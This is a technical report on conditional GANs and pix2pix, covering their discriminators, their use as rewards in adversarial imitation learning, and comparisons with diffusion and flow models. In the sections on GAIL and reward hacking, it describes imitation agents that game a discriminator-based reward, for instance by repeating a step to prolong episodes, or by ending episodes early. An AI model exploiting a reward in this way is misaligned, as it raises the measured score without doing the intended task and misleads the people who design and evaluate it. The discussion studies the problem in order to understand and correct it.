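# Conditional GANs for image-to-image translation and their discriminators as reward signals

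## Generators, discriminators and rewards

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method that trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces outputs, such as images, and the discriminator learns to tell them apart from real examples. The generator learns to produce outputs that the discriminator scores as real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive an input, such as a class label or a sketch, and the discriminator has to decide whether an output is a real match for that input. A well-known use is image-to-image translation, which turns one kind of picture into another, and pix2pix is the standard system for it.

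A conditional discriminator is therefore a learned measure of how well an output fits its input. In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and researchers have used the discriminator's score as that reward. Whether the score is a good reward depends on what it means, which can be stated exactly for an idealised discriminator.

### The game and its conditional form

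Let y be an output, z a vector of random noise, and D(y) the discriminator's estimate of the probability that y is real. The two networks play this game:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real examples and the second is over generated ones; all logarithms are natural. The discriminator raises the total by scoring real examples near 1 and generated ones near 0, and the generator lowers it by producing outputs that D scores highly. Training alternates between k updates of the discriminator and one of the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, since fully optimising the discriminator in every round would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset.

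Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, added the condition by feeding it to both networks. With x for the condition (their own letters are the other way round), the game becomes:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))]

Now the first average runs over real pairs, each a condition with its true output, and the second runs over fake pairs, each a condition with the generator's output for it. Mirza and Osindero tried this on handwritten digits, with the digit's class as the condition, and on generating tags for Flickr photographs. The digit results were modest, with the conditional model scoring 132 on a rough likelihood estimate where higher is better, compared with 225 for the original unconditional GAN. They presented the work as a proof of concept.

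Their discriminator passes the condition and the output through separate layers and then joins the two. Bourou, Mezger and Genovesio (2024) survey the alternatives in *GANs Conditioning Methods*. A projection discriminator takes an inner product between a vector for the condition and the features of the output, and adds a term for the output alone. In an auxiliary-classifier GAN, the discriminator computes its real-or-fake score without the condition, so that score alone can't be used to tell whether an output fits its input. A second head predicts the class.

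### What the best possible discriminator computes

Hold the generator fixed and ask which D maximises the conditional objective. If condition x turns up with probability p(x), then a given pair (x, y) has density a = p(x) p_data(y|x) among the real pairs and b = p(x) p_gen(y|x) among the fake ones. Its contribution to the objective is a log D + b log(1 − D). The derivative with respect to D is a/D − b/(1 − D), which is zero at D = a/(a + b). The factor p(x) appears in every term, so it cancels:

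D*(x, y) = p_data(y|x) / (p_data(y|x) + p_gen(y|x))

This is the optimal-discriminator result of Goodfellow and colleagues applied to pairs. Because of the cancellation, an output doesn't score lower merely because its condition is rare. But the cancellation happens only if the conditions in real and fake pairs come from the same distribution. If an agent trains on one pool of target images while the real pairs come from another, an extra factor stays in the ratio, and the discriminator can separate the pairs partly by looking at the target alone.

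If an output has probability 0.6 in the data and 0.2 under the generator for some condition, then D* = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The odds that the pair is real are 3 to 1, and the log-odds are ln 3, about 1.10. In general, the log-odds equal ln(p_data/p_gen). This is the logit, the number the network computes before it converts it to a value between 0 and 1.

A second output, with probability 0.3 in the data and 0.05 under the generator, has a higher D* of 0.86, although it is half as common in the data as the first. The score therefore measures how far the generator underproduces an output, which makes it useful for steering the generator towards what it is missing but misleading as a grade. As the generator raises the first output's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, D* falls from 0.75 to 0.5 even though the output itself has not changed. Once the generator matches the data, D* is 0.5 everywhere and can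 no longer rank outputs. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) makes the same point about agents that copy an expert, where a discriminator trained to optimality ends up at 0.5 for both the expert's behaviour and the agent's.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the ideal analysis does not hold for finite models and finite samples. Training can cycle, the generator can collapse onto a few outputs, and the discriminator's loss may track perceived quality poorly.

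### Saturation

Early in training, the generator is poor, so the discriminator separates real images from fakes almost perfectly and scores every fake close to 0. A discriminator is saturated when it separates the two so well that its scores no longer rank the fakes.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already recognised part of the problem. The generator's term log(1 − D) has slope −D with respect to the discriminator's logit, so the slope is nearly zero at D = 0.001. They proposed that the generator instead maximise log D. Its slope is 1 − D, which stays close to 1 for bad fakes.

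That helps, but Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that the problem has a deeper cause. Real images lie on a low-dimensional sheet in the space of all possible pixel arrays, and the generator's outputs lie on another because it builds them from a small noise vector. Two such sheets almost never coincide over more than a negligible region, so there is a perfect discriminator that equals 1 on real images and 0 on generated ones, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere on both sheets. To check this, they froze an image generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data and trained a new discriminator from scratch against each version. The discriminator's accuracy reached 1 even against the generator with 25 passes, whose samples looked remarkably good, and sometimes it took fewer than 50 iterations.

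A perfect discriminator gives every fake the same score, however close it is to the real data, so the score cannot reward progress. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, count this saturation among the main difficulties for robots and animated characters that learn from recorded motion, because the learners' first attempts look nothing like the recordings.

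### The Wasserstein discriminator

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) trains the discriminator to estimate the Wasserstein, or earth-mover, distance between the real and generated distributions. This distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the mass moved times the distance it travels. For the paper's example of two parallel line segments a distance θ apart, the Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the segments approach each other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which an ordinary GAN minimises when its discriminator is optimal, stays at log 2 for every nonzero θ and drops to 0 only when the segments meet, so it gives the generator no gradient to follow.

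Nobody can search over all ways of moving the mass, but a duality theorem gives the same distance in another form:

W = max over f of E_real[f(y)] − E_gen[f(y)], where |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ ‖u − v‖ for all u and v

The function f must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the scores of any two inputs may differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. Otherwise, the discriminator could widen the gap forever by multiplying its scores. The condition limits the slope of the scores but not their size, and the discriminator doesn't flatten out as it improves. The original paper calls this network a critic, but that word has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, so this report uses "discriminator".

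Enforcing the condition took two attempts. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to a small interval such as [−0.01, 0.01], and themselves called this "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed that clipping drives the discriminator towards very simple functions, and that gradients in deep networks then explode or vanish. They replaced it with a gradient penalty. The discriminator minimises

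E_gen[D(y)] − E_real[D(y)] + λ E[(‖∇D(ŷ)‖ − 1)²]

where ŷ is a random point on the straight line between a real example and a produced one, λ is 10, and the discriminator gets five updates for each update of the generator. In one test they trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet pictures. With an Inception score of 5 (an automatic measure of image quality and variety) as the bar, 147 architectures succeeded only with the penalty and none only with the ordinary GAN objective, while 42 succeeded with both and 11 with neither.

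The theory behind the gradient penalty concerns lines between optimally matched points, but in practice the points are paired at random. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) points out that the penalised network therefore doesn't necessarily estimate the Wasserstein distance, and that the same penalty also improves GANs with other objectives. Perhaps the penalty helps mainly by keeping the discriminator's slope gentle. Adding a constant to every score leaves the Wasserstein objective unchanged, so the discriminator's zero point is arbitrary, which matters when its scores are used as rewards.

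### Policies, returns and rewards

A reinforcement learning agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, here a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose actions. The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. A sparse reward is zero nearly all the time, for instance 1 when a robot finishes its task and 0 otherwise, so an agent that starts by acting at random may never receive a nonzero reward. A dense reward gives an informative number at every step, but someone normally has to design it by hand. A discriminator is appealing partly because it can score intermediate states after training on examples alone.

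Policy-gradient methods are the usual way to learn from such numbers. The policy outputs a probability for each action, the agent samples actions and acts, and the algorithm then makes the actions that led to high returns more probable. In symbols, the update follows the average of

∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and Q(s, a) is the return that followed. Many versions add a value network, which predicts the future reward from each state, and subtract its prediction from Q so that an action counts as good only if it did better than expected. The formula differentiates the policy and nothing else.

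An ordinary GAN uses its discriminator as a loss. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the score through the discriminator to the output, where it gives each pixel a direction in which to change, and then to the generator's weights. This requires every operation between the weights and the score to be differentiable, and a paint program, a physics simulator or a real robot in front of a camera usually isn't. When the discriminator serves as a reward, the learner receives only its score. The "generator" is then the policy together with its environment, and the environment doesn't have to be differentiable. However, a single number carries much less information than a direction for every pixel, so the agent needs many more attempts.

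### GAIL and the sign of the reward

The adversarial reward, a reward computed from a discriminator's score, goes back to *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). Its method, GAIL, uses recordings of an expert's states and actions. It runs the current policy, updates a discriminator to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's, takes one policy-gradient step with the discriminator's output as the reward, and repeats. In GAIL, the distribution of states doesn't cancel out of D*, because the policy influences which states it visits. The reward can therefore be lower for states the expert rarely visits, as well as for actions the expert rarely takes in a given state.

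Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning (supervised copying of the expert's actions) never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on a simple reaching task. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that 200 recorded expert transitions are enough for GAIL on most of these tasks, but that the policy may need as many as 25 million transitions from its own practice runs.

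In Ho and Ermon's notation, D is high for the agent's pairs. If D is flipped so that high values mean expert-like, their reward is −log(1 − D). Two other common rewards are log D and the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), which the later method AIRL uses.

| | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at D = 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| Reward at D = 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
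| Reward at D = 0.75 | 1.39 | −0.29 | 1.10 |
| Sign | positive | negative | either |
| Pressure on episode length | longer | shorter | varies with D |

All three rewards increase with D, so they rank single outputs identically. They can lead to different behavior when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, because most implementations give zero reward after the episode ends. Positive rewards at each step then encourage the agent to prolong the episode, while negative rewards encourage it to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

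Kostrikov and colleagues give a small example of the first. An expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each one's steps, so D* is 1/2 there. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the imitator's, so D* is 2/3. The step back never occurs in the expert's data, so D* is 0. With the reward −log(1 − D) and γ = 0.99, the expert's direct route returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44, so the agent gains by repeating the step from 1 to 2 even though the discriminator is optimal and the step back earns no reward.

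Log-odds rewards can take either sign, and *Addressing reward bias* describes such rewards as unbiased. Kostrikov and colleagues disagree. They argue that early in training the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so most log-odds are negative and the agent learns to end episodes early. Later experiments support their view. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) compared the formulas on locomotion tasks with a fixed length of 1,000 steps and on small arcade games that can end early. Log-odds did slightly better than GAIL's formula on the locomotion tasks but poorly on the games, where log D also did poorly. They suggest that mostly negative rewards are the likely cause.

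One solution is to make every episode the same length. Kostrikov and colleagues instead treat each finished episode as continuing in a specially marked "absorbing" state, which the discriminator learns to score like any other. Even with these changes, no reward formula is best in every case. In the large comparison in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), log-odds did best when a trained agent had supplied the demonstrations, with log D close behind, and −log(1 − D) did best when humans had supplied them. A Wasserstein discriminator's scores have an arbitrary zero point, so shifting them by a constant can change the sign of the reward.

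The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues found that a reward with the right sign for its task may produce good results with no expert data. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this with two three-state tasks, one that gives a reward of +1 at every step and one that gives −1. An algorithm biased toward stopping early does well on the second and badly on the first. A walking task that ends when the robot falls is much like the +1 task, so success at it may owe little to what the discriminator has learned.

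Chirra and colleagues also searched for a better formula by having a language model write and recombine 200 candidates. The best was 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1), where ℓ is the log-odds. Its value always lies between 0 and 1. At ℓ = −2, typical of near-random behaviour, it gives about 0.002, compared with 0.13 for GAIL's formula. On the game used for the search, it raised normalised returns by 12.5% over GAIL. Because the reward is never negative, the agent still has an incentive to prolong an episode.

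### Reward hacking

The agent that circles for extra reward is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions that order policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. A learned discriminator will hardly ever order policies exactly as its designers would, so in principle it is hackable.

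*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping kinds. In some, the reward itself is flawed, as it is for the circling agent. In others, the reward is reasonable but a bug or gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the task. A discriminator used as a reward keeps its errors if it is frozen after training, and a policy can go on moving towards outputs that the discriminator overrates. A co-trained discriminator keeps training on the agent's newest outputs as fakes, so an exploit tends to lose its value once the agent uses it often. The same updates also lower the scores of good outputs towards 0.5 as the agent learns to produce them.

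## pix2pix and training on paired images

In paired image-to-image translation, the model is conditioned on one picture and outputs another, such as an aerial photograph from a street map of the same blocks or a photograph of a shoe from its outline. Researchers used to build a separate method for each such task, usually with a hand-designed loss. In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) used one conditional GAN for all of them and changed only the training data. The method, known as pix2pix after their software, turned label maps into street scenes, maps into aerial photographs and back, grey photographs into colour ones and daylight into night. It sometimes needed little data. For building façades, it gave decent results after less than two hours of training on 400 pictures with one graphics card.

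Isola and colleagues also trained versions with and without the condition as an input to the discriminator, and with and without a pixel loss alongside the adversarial loss. These comparisons are early evidence of what a conditional discriminator's score contributes.

### Why pixel losses blur

The simplest way to train a translator is to compare its output with the true picture pixel by pixel, using either the absolute difference (the L1 loss) or the squared difference (the L2 loss). This causes problems when an input allows several outputs. Suppose a pixel lies where a window frame might or might not be. Given the input, the pixel is black (0) with probability 0.4, grey (0.5) with probability 0.2 and white (1) with probability 0.4, but the network has to choose one value.

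| Value chosen | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is right | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Expected L1 loss | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Expected L2 loss | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Both losses favour grey, the least likely of the three. The best choice is the mean of the possible values under L2 and their median under L1, and here both are 0.5. When this happens at every pixel near an uncertain edge, the edge blurs. Uncertain colours turn greyish for the same reason. Isola and colleagues measured a narrower range of colours in the output of a network trained with L1 alone than in real street photographs.

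pix2pix uses L1 rather than L2 because L1 blurs a little less. If a pixel were 0 with probability 0.6 and took each of two other values with probability 0.2, minimizing L1 would give 0, while minimizing L2 would give 0.3, a value the pixel never takes.

Unlike a pixel loss, a discriminator discourages the generator from always choosing grey. If the generator always outputs 0.5, the optimal discriminator scores grey at 0.2/(0.2 + 1), about 0.17, and black and white at 1, so the generator gains by switching to either. If it switches to black every time, the score for black falls to 0.4/1.4, about 0.29, and white scores higher. No single output is stable. The scores all reach 0.5 only when the generator produces all three values at random, in the right proportions. A real discriminator also looks at many pixels together, so it can penalise a soft edge as a pattern, whereas a pixel loss treats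 each pixel separately.

### The objective and one training step

pix2pix adds an L1 term to the conditional GAN objective, with the input picture as the condition x:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x, G(x, z)))] + λ E[‖y − G(x, z)‖₁]

The weight λ on the L1 term is 100, but the L1 and adversarial terms have different scales. Implementations usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1 and average the L1 error over all pixels. An average error of 0.1 then adds 10 to the generator's loss, while a discriminator output of 0.5, midway between real and fake, adds 0.69. Loss sizes don't translate directly into gradient sizes, but L1 is clearly more than a small correction. Honey, Helbo and Petersen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of GAN and Diffusion for MRI-to-CT translation*, tried weights from 50 to 150 on medical scans and found none notably better than 100.

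One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of 1 to 10 pairs and run the generator on the inputs.
2. Stack each input with its true output, as extra channels of one image, to make a real pair. Stack the same input with the generated output to make a fake pair.
3. Update the discriminator once, to raise log D on the real pairs and log(1 − D) on the fake pairs. Halve this objective before taking the gradient.
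4. Score the fake pairs with the updated discriminator, and update the generator once, to lower −log D plus 100 times the L1 loss.

The generator's adversarial loss is −log D, which Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed to counter vanishing gradients. Both networks are trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, using a learning rate of 0.0002 and momentum parameters β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.999.

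Isola and colleagues halve the discriminator's objective to slow its learning relative to the generator's. This probably has little effect, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant leaves the steps nearly unchanged. Updating the discriminator less often slows it more reliably. When Honey and colleagues trained pix2pix, the discriminator quickly became so good that the generator received almost only negative feedback, which is the saturation problem again. They tried several update schedules, and training was most stable when they updated the discriminator at every tenth data point.

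### The U-Net generator

Networks that turn one picture into another often use an encoder-decoder design. In pix2pix's version, eight convolutional layers each halve the width and height, reducing a 256 × 256 picture to a single position with 512 channels. Eight more layers then expand it again. A 256 × 256 colour picture holds 196,608 numbers, but the decoder receives only 512 numbers from the encoder.

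Passing everything through a narrow middle layer is wasteful when the input and output share a layout. A grey photograph and its coloured version have edges in the same places, so the network shouldn't have to compress the edges and then rebuild them. The U-Net, which pix2pix adopted from biomedical image segmentation, adds skip connections. In a network of n layers, a skip connection copies the channels of layer i and appends them to those of layer n − i, the mirrored layer in the decoder. Fine detail can then bypass the narrow middle, which only has to handle what depends on the whole picture.

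An error in the original experiments suggests that the generator's innermost layer sometimes mattered little. Batch normalisation subtracts from each channel its average over the batch and over all positions. The innermost layer has only one position, so with a batch size of 1 that average is the value itself and the result is always zero. The layer therefore contributed nothing in any experiment with that batch size. Isola and colleagues reported the error, fixed it in their public code, and saw little difference afterwards. The same error would have broken a plain encoder-decoder, which has no other route from input to output.

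### The PatchGAN discriminator

The discriminator scores each overlapping 70 × 70 pixel patch of the image as real or fake, then averages the scores. Isola and colleagues call this a PatchGAN.

When the position of an edge is uncertain by a few pixels, L1 still gets the areas on both sides about right and gets only the strip between them wrong. It therefore already handles the low frequencies of the picture, which are the broad areas of light and colour. The discriminator is needed for crisp local detail, which it can judge from small pieces of the picture. A small discriminator also has fewer parameters, runs faster, and works on pictures of any size.

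A PatchGAN treats pixels further apart than one patch as independent, so it can't detect that the left half of a façade is brick and the right half concrete if each half looks fine by itself. Isola and colleagues therefore describe it as a kind of texture or style loss. Conditioning on the input partly compensates for this, because the discriminator receives each output patch with the corresponding input patch and can check that the two match. When the input fixes the layout, an output whose patches all match will have the right layout too.

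### The noise that the generator ignored

Ideally, different noise vectors would produce different plausible outputs for one input. Isola and colleagues first supplied Gaussian noise alongside the input picture, but the generator learned to ignore it. In the final system, the only noise was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in three of the decoder's layers. They left dropout on after training, but the outputs still varied only slightly.

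The training objective does little to make the generator use the noise. L1 is lowest when every noise vector leads to the same median value. Most inputs in the data have only one true output, so the discriminator is rarely trained on two different real outputs for the same input and gets little signal that variety is missing. pix2pix is in effect deterministic. It can output black or white for the grey pixel above, but it can't reproduce the 40–20–40 split. Isola and colleagues left this as an open question.

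### The Cityscapes experiments

The most informative tests used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which people have labelled every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The generator produced a photograph from each label map. To score the results, Isola and colleagues used a segmentation network trained on the real photographs to label the generated ones, then compared those labels with the original map. Real photographs score 0.80 for per-pixel accuracy, rather than 1, because the segmentation network makes mistakes. The score reflects how well the image matches the label map as well as how realistic it is, so a convincing photograph of the wrong street would score badly.

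| Loss | Per-pixel accuracy | Per-class accuracy | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Unconditional discriminator | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Conditional discriminator | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| L1 + unconditional discriminator | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| L1 + conditional discriminator | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Real photographs | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

In the run that scored 0.22, the discriminator received only the photograph and there was no pixel loss, so nothing in the training compared the output with the label map. The generator produced nearly the same picture for every input. The run's per-class accuracy was 0.05. Giving every pixel the same label would score the same, because Cityscapes evaluates 19 classes and 1/19 rounds to 0.05. The per-pixel accuracy of 0.22 probably reflects little more than the resemblance between street scenes, with road at the bottom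 and buildings at the sides.

An ideal unconditional discriminator would have penalised the repetition, because the generator was producing one picture far more often than it occurs in the data. The actual discriminator failed to prevent it. But even an ideal one can't penalise a mismatch between a picture and its label map, because its score, p_data(y)/(p_data(y) + p_gen(y)), doesn't depend on the condition x. A generator that produced a perfect variety of streets but assigned them to label maps at random would score 0.5 everywhere, the same as one that matched every street to its map. An agent with such a score as its reward would receive as much for reaching the wrong target as for reaching the right one.

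Showing the label map to the discriminator raised the accuracy from 0.22 to 0.57. There was no pixel loss, so the generator must have learned to connect input and output entirely from the discriminator's score. This is good evidence that a conditional discriminator can teach a generator to match its condition. The accuracy was also well above the 0.42 from L1 alone, although L1 compares every output directly with the target image.

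Once L1 is present, however, the condition in the discriminator makes hardly any difference. The score is 0.64 without it and 0.66 with it, and all three measures favour the conditional version only slightly. L1 ties each output to the true photograph for that label map, so it may supply much of the conditioning in the complete system. The gap of 0.02 is also small compared with the variation between experiments. In a separate comparison with batches of 10 images instead of 1, the complete system scored 0.55 and L1 alone scored 0.48. Isola and colleagues attribute such differences between experiments to batch size and chance.

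That separate comparison tested the U-Net. Without skip connections, the generator scored 0.35 with L1 and 0.29 with L1 plus the conditional discriminator. With them, it scored 0.48 and 0.55, respectively. The discriminator improved the score only when the generator had skip connections to carry detail directly, and lowered it otherwise.

Changing the size of the discriminator's patches, with L1 always present, gave these results:

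| Patch size | Per-pixel accuracy | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.39 | more colourful than L1 alone, no sharper |
| 16 × 16 | 0.65 | sharp, with repeating tiles |
| 70 × 70 | 0.66 | sharp, with fewer tiles |
| 286 × 286 (whole picture) | 0.42 | similar to 70 × 70 |

A discriminator that takes single pixels as input can only assess colour. It produced a red bus where L1 loss had produced a grey one, but the bus was just as blurred. The last row is surprising because a discriminator that covers the whole picture could in principle do everything the smaller ones do. Enlarging the discriminator's view to the whole picture lowered accuracy by a third, although the pictures looked much the same. Isola and colleagues suggest that this discriminator is harder to train because it has many more parameters and more layers.

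### Human judges, and a task where L1 won

Isola and colleagues also asked online workers to tell real pictures from generated ones. In each trial, a worker saw one of each for one second apiece and then said which was fake, so perfect fakes would fool people half the time. About 50 workers judged each method, and each worker completed 40 scored trials.

Aerial photographs that pix2pix generated from maps fooled human judges in 18.9% of trials, compared with 0.8% for training with L1 loss alone. In the opposite direction, from photograph to map, the figures were 6.1% and 2.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Maps consist of straight lines and flat colours, so small errors may stand out more than they do in a cluttered photograph. In both directions, the real and the fake picture came from different inputs, so the test measured only whether an output looked real, not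 whether a photograph showed the streets on its map.

On colouring grey photographs, pix2pix fooled people in 22.5% of trials and lost to a method built specifically for that job, which reached 27.8%.

The discriminator did worse still on labelling, the reverse of the Cityscapes task, in which the network produces a label map from a photograph. L1 alone reached a per-pixel accuracy of 0.86, the conditional discriminator alone 0.74, and the two together 0.83. The adversarial versions drew crisp label maps that looked right at a glance but contained many small objects that weren't in the photograph. Isola and colleagues explain that labelling is less ambiguous than making photographs. A street photograph has more or less one correct label map, so L1 has no alternatives to average, and training with a discriminator to add realistic detail only adds errors. The same should hold for rewards. If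 a task has a single right outcome and the designer can measure the distance to it, a discriminator is worth training only if it works better as a reward than that distance.

### pix2pixHD

The original pix2pix worked at 256 × 256 pixels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis and Semantic Manipulation with Conditional GANs*, found it unstable at higher resolutions and built pix2pixHD, a successor for 2048 × 1024 images. Its generator first learns to produce an image at half the width and height, and a second network then refines the result to full size. Three PatchGAN-style discriminators of identical design process the image at full, half and quarter scale. The coarsest-scale discriminator covers the largest area of the scene, while the finest-scale one evaluates detail.

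pix2pixHD replaces the pixel loss with feature matching. The discriminator processes the real pair and the fake pair, and the generator has to make the activations inside the discriminator similar for both:

L_FM = E[Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) ‖Dᵢ(x, y) − Dᵢ(x, G(x))‖₁]

Dᵢ denotes the activations of layer i, and Nᵢ their number. Like L1, the sum measures distance to the one true output, but it compares features that the discriminator has learned to use for telling real from fake. It also gives the generator thousands of numbers to match for each pair, whereas the adversarial loss provides only real-or-fake scores.

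People preferred pix2pixHD's pictures to those of pix2pix in 94% of comparisons. When a segmentation network labelled the pictures, the overlap with the original label maps was 0.64 for pix2pixHD, 0.39 for pix2pix and 0.69 for real photographs. Most of the gain over pix2pix seems to have come from the generator. Replacing only the generator with a U-Net lowered the overlap to 0.39, while using one discriminator instead of three lowered it only to 0.58. People also preferred the new generator's pictures to the U-Net's in 80% of comparisons. They preferred the full system to one trained on the adversarial loss alone in 69%, but the full system added both feature matching and a feature loss from a pretrained network, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. *TReFT* (2025) traces this line of work from pix2pixHD to SPADE, which feeds the label map into the generator's normalisation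 layers, and notes that all these methods still need large sets of paired images, which are often hard to get.

### Diffusion and flow models take over

Most new work on paired translation builds on diffusion or flow models. A diffusion model begins with random noise and removes it over many steps. A flow model learns a velocity for every point between a starting point and a finished picture, and follows it in steps. A diffusion bridge starts from the input picture instead of pure noise. All of them train by plain regression, with no discriminator.

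Like the regression that produced the grey pixel, these models average over possible pictures. They don't blur because each step averages only over the pictures still compatible with the current, partly noisy one. As the noise shrinks, so does this set of pictures, and different starting noise leads to different results. This no longer works if the path starts at the input picture and contains no noise. Shimotsumagari, Uchida and Takezaki (2026) point out in *One-to-Many* that such a flow averages the directions towards all compatible targets and gives one output per input. Their model, O2MFlow, adds 16 numbers that describe appearance. An encoder extracts them from the true output during training, and afterwards the user draws them at random, which gives the kind of varied outputs that pix2pix's noise failed to produce.

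They compared their model with pix2pix, a bridge called BDBM and several others on three of the datasets from the pix2pix paper, in both directions. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better.

| Task | pix2pix | BDBM | O2MFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges to shoe photo | 99.7 | 44.1 | 50.9 |
| Edges to handbag photo | 96.3 | 60.2 | 69.1 |
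| Labels to façade photo | 252.8 | 113.6 | 109.8 |
| Shoe photo to edges | 36.7 | 44.0 | 22.6 |
| Handbag photo to edges | 46.0 | 35.2 | 32.3 |
| Façade photo to labels | 188.7 | 72.2 | 74.7 |

pix2pix is far behind at making photographs. It holds up better at turning photographs of shoes and handbags into edges, where there is roughly one right answer. The comparison may be a little unfair to it, because Shimotsumagari and colleagues used pictures of only 64 × 64 pixels, so a standard 70 × 70 patch would cover more than the entire picture. But the gaps on photographs are too wide for that to be the likely explanation.

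Medical imaging is the field where both kinds of model still compete directly. *PredRA* (2026) describes a rapid move to diffusion for generating brain scans, translating between types of scan and filling in missing ones, and *SANA I2I* (2026) applies flow matching to paired images to reduce artefacts in fetal MRI. Each kind has won some head-to-head tests. Honey and colleagues turned MRI slices of the brain and pelvis into CT slices with pix2pix and with Palette, a standard diffusion model. Palette did better on FID (15.7 against 88.8, where lower is better), on structural similarity (0.872 against 0.838, where 1 is a perfect match) and on whether segmentation software found the same organs. It took about ten days to train, compared with three for pix2pix, and was about 378 times slower at producing images.

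*Benchmarking GANs, Diffusion Models, and Flow Matching for T1w-to-T2w MRI Translation* (Moschetto, Puglisi and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite ranking for translation between two types of brain MRI scan. All its models used the same U-Net backbone.

| Model | Structural similarity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| pix2pix | 0.862 | 0.05 |
| Flow from the input scan | 0.732 | 11.6 |
| Flow from noise | 0.715 | 11.9 |
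| Diffusion | 0.469 | 41.3 |
| Diffusion with ControlNet | 0.363 | 57.9 |

pix2pix also carried visible brain lesions over correctly, while the flow models sometimes painted healthy tissue over them. The result needs some care. The data came to one slice from each of about 2,200 people, and Moschetto and colleagues themselves say that flow models overfit on so little and that the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Their measures all compare the output with the one true scan, which suits a method with a heavy L1 term. And the diffusion model's squared error was nearly 95 times that of pix2pix, which looks less like a narrow defeat than like a model that never learned the task. Still, with small, well-aligned datasets and little ambiguity, the 2016 recipe remains hard to beat.

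### A benchmark that measures the condition directly

It is hard to measure exactly how well an output image fits its input. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (Krüger, Materne and colleagues, January 2026) presents a benchmark where the fit can be measured, in which the task is to design a gas turbine combustor. The condition consists of three target properties: how unevenly fuel and air mix, how much pressure the combustor loses, and how fast acoustic vibrations grow in it. The output is six design parameters, such as the diameter of the mixing tube. One full simulation takes about 96 core-hours, so the benchmark uses fast neural networks trained on such simulations to calculate the properties of each generated design. The error is the difference between those properties and the targets.

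One contestant was a conditional GAN with a Wasserstein discriminator and the usual gradient penalty. Another used flow matching. Their mean absolute errors, for different numbers of training examples, were:

| Property and model | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven mixing, GAN | 0.0366 | 0.0244 | 0.0170 | 0.0174 |
| Uneven mixing, flow | 0.0520 | 0.0118 | 0.0045 | 0.0029 |
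| Pressure loss, GAN | 0.00061 | 0.00033 | 0.00027 | 0.00025 |
| Pressure loss, flow | 0.00025 | 0.00011 | 0.00006 | 0.00004 |
| Vibration growth, GAN | 0.0685 | 0.0505 | 0.0320 | 0.0352 |
| Vibration growth, flow | 0.0394 | 0.0199 | 0.0111 | 0.0087 |

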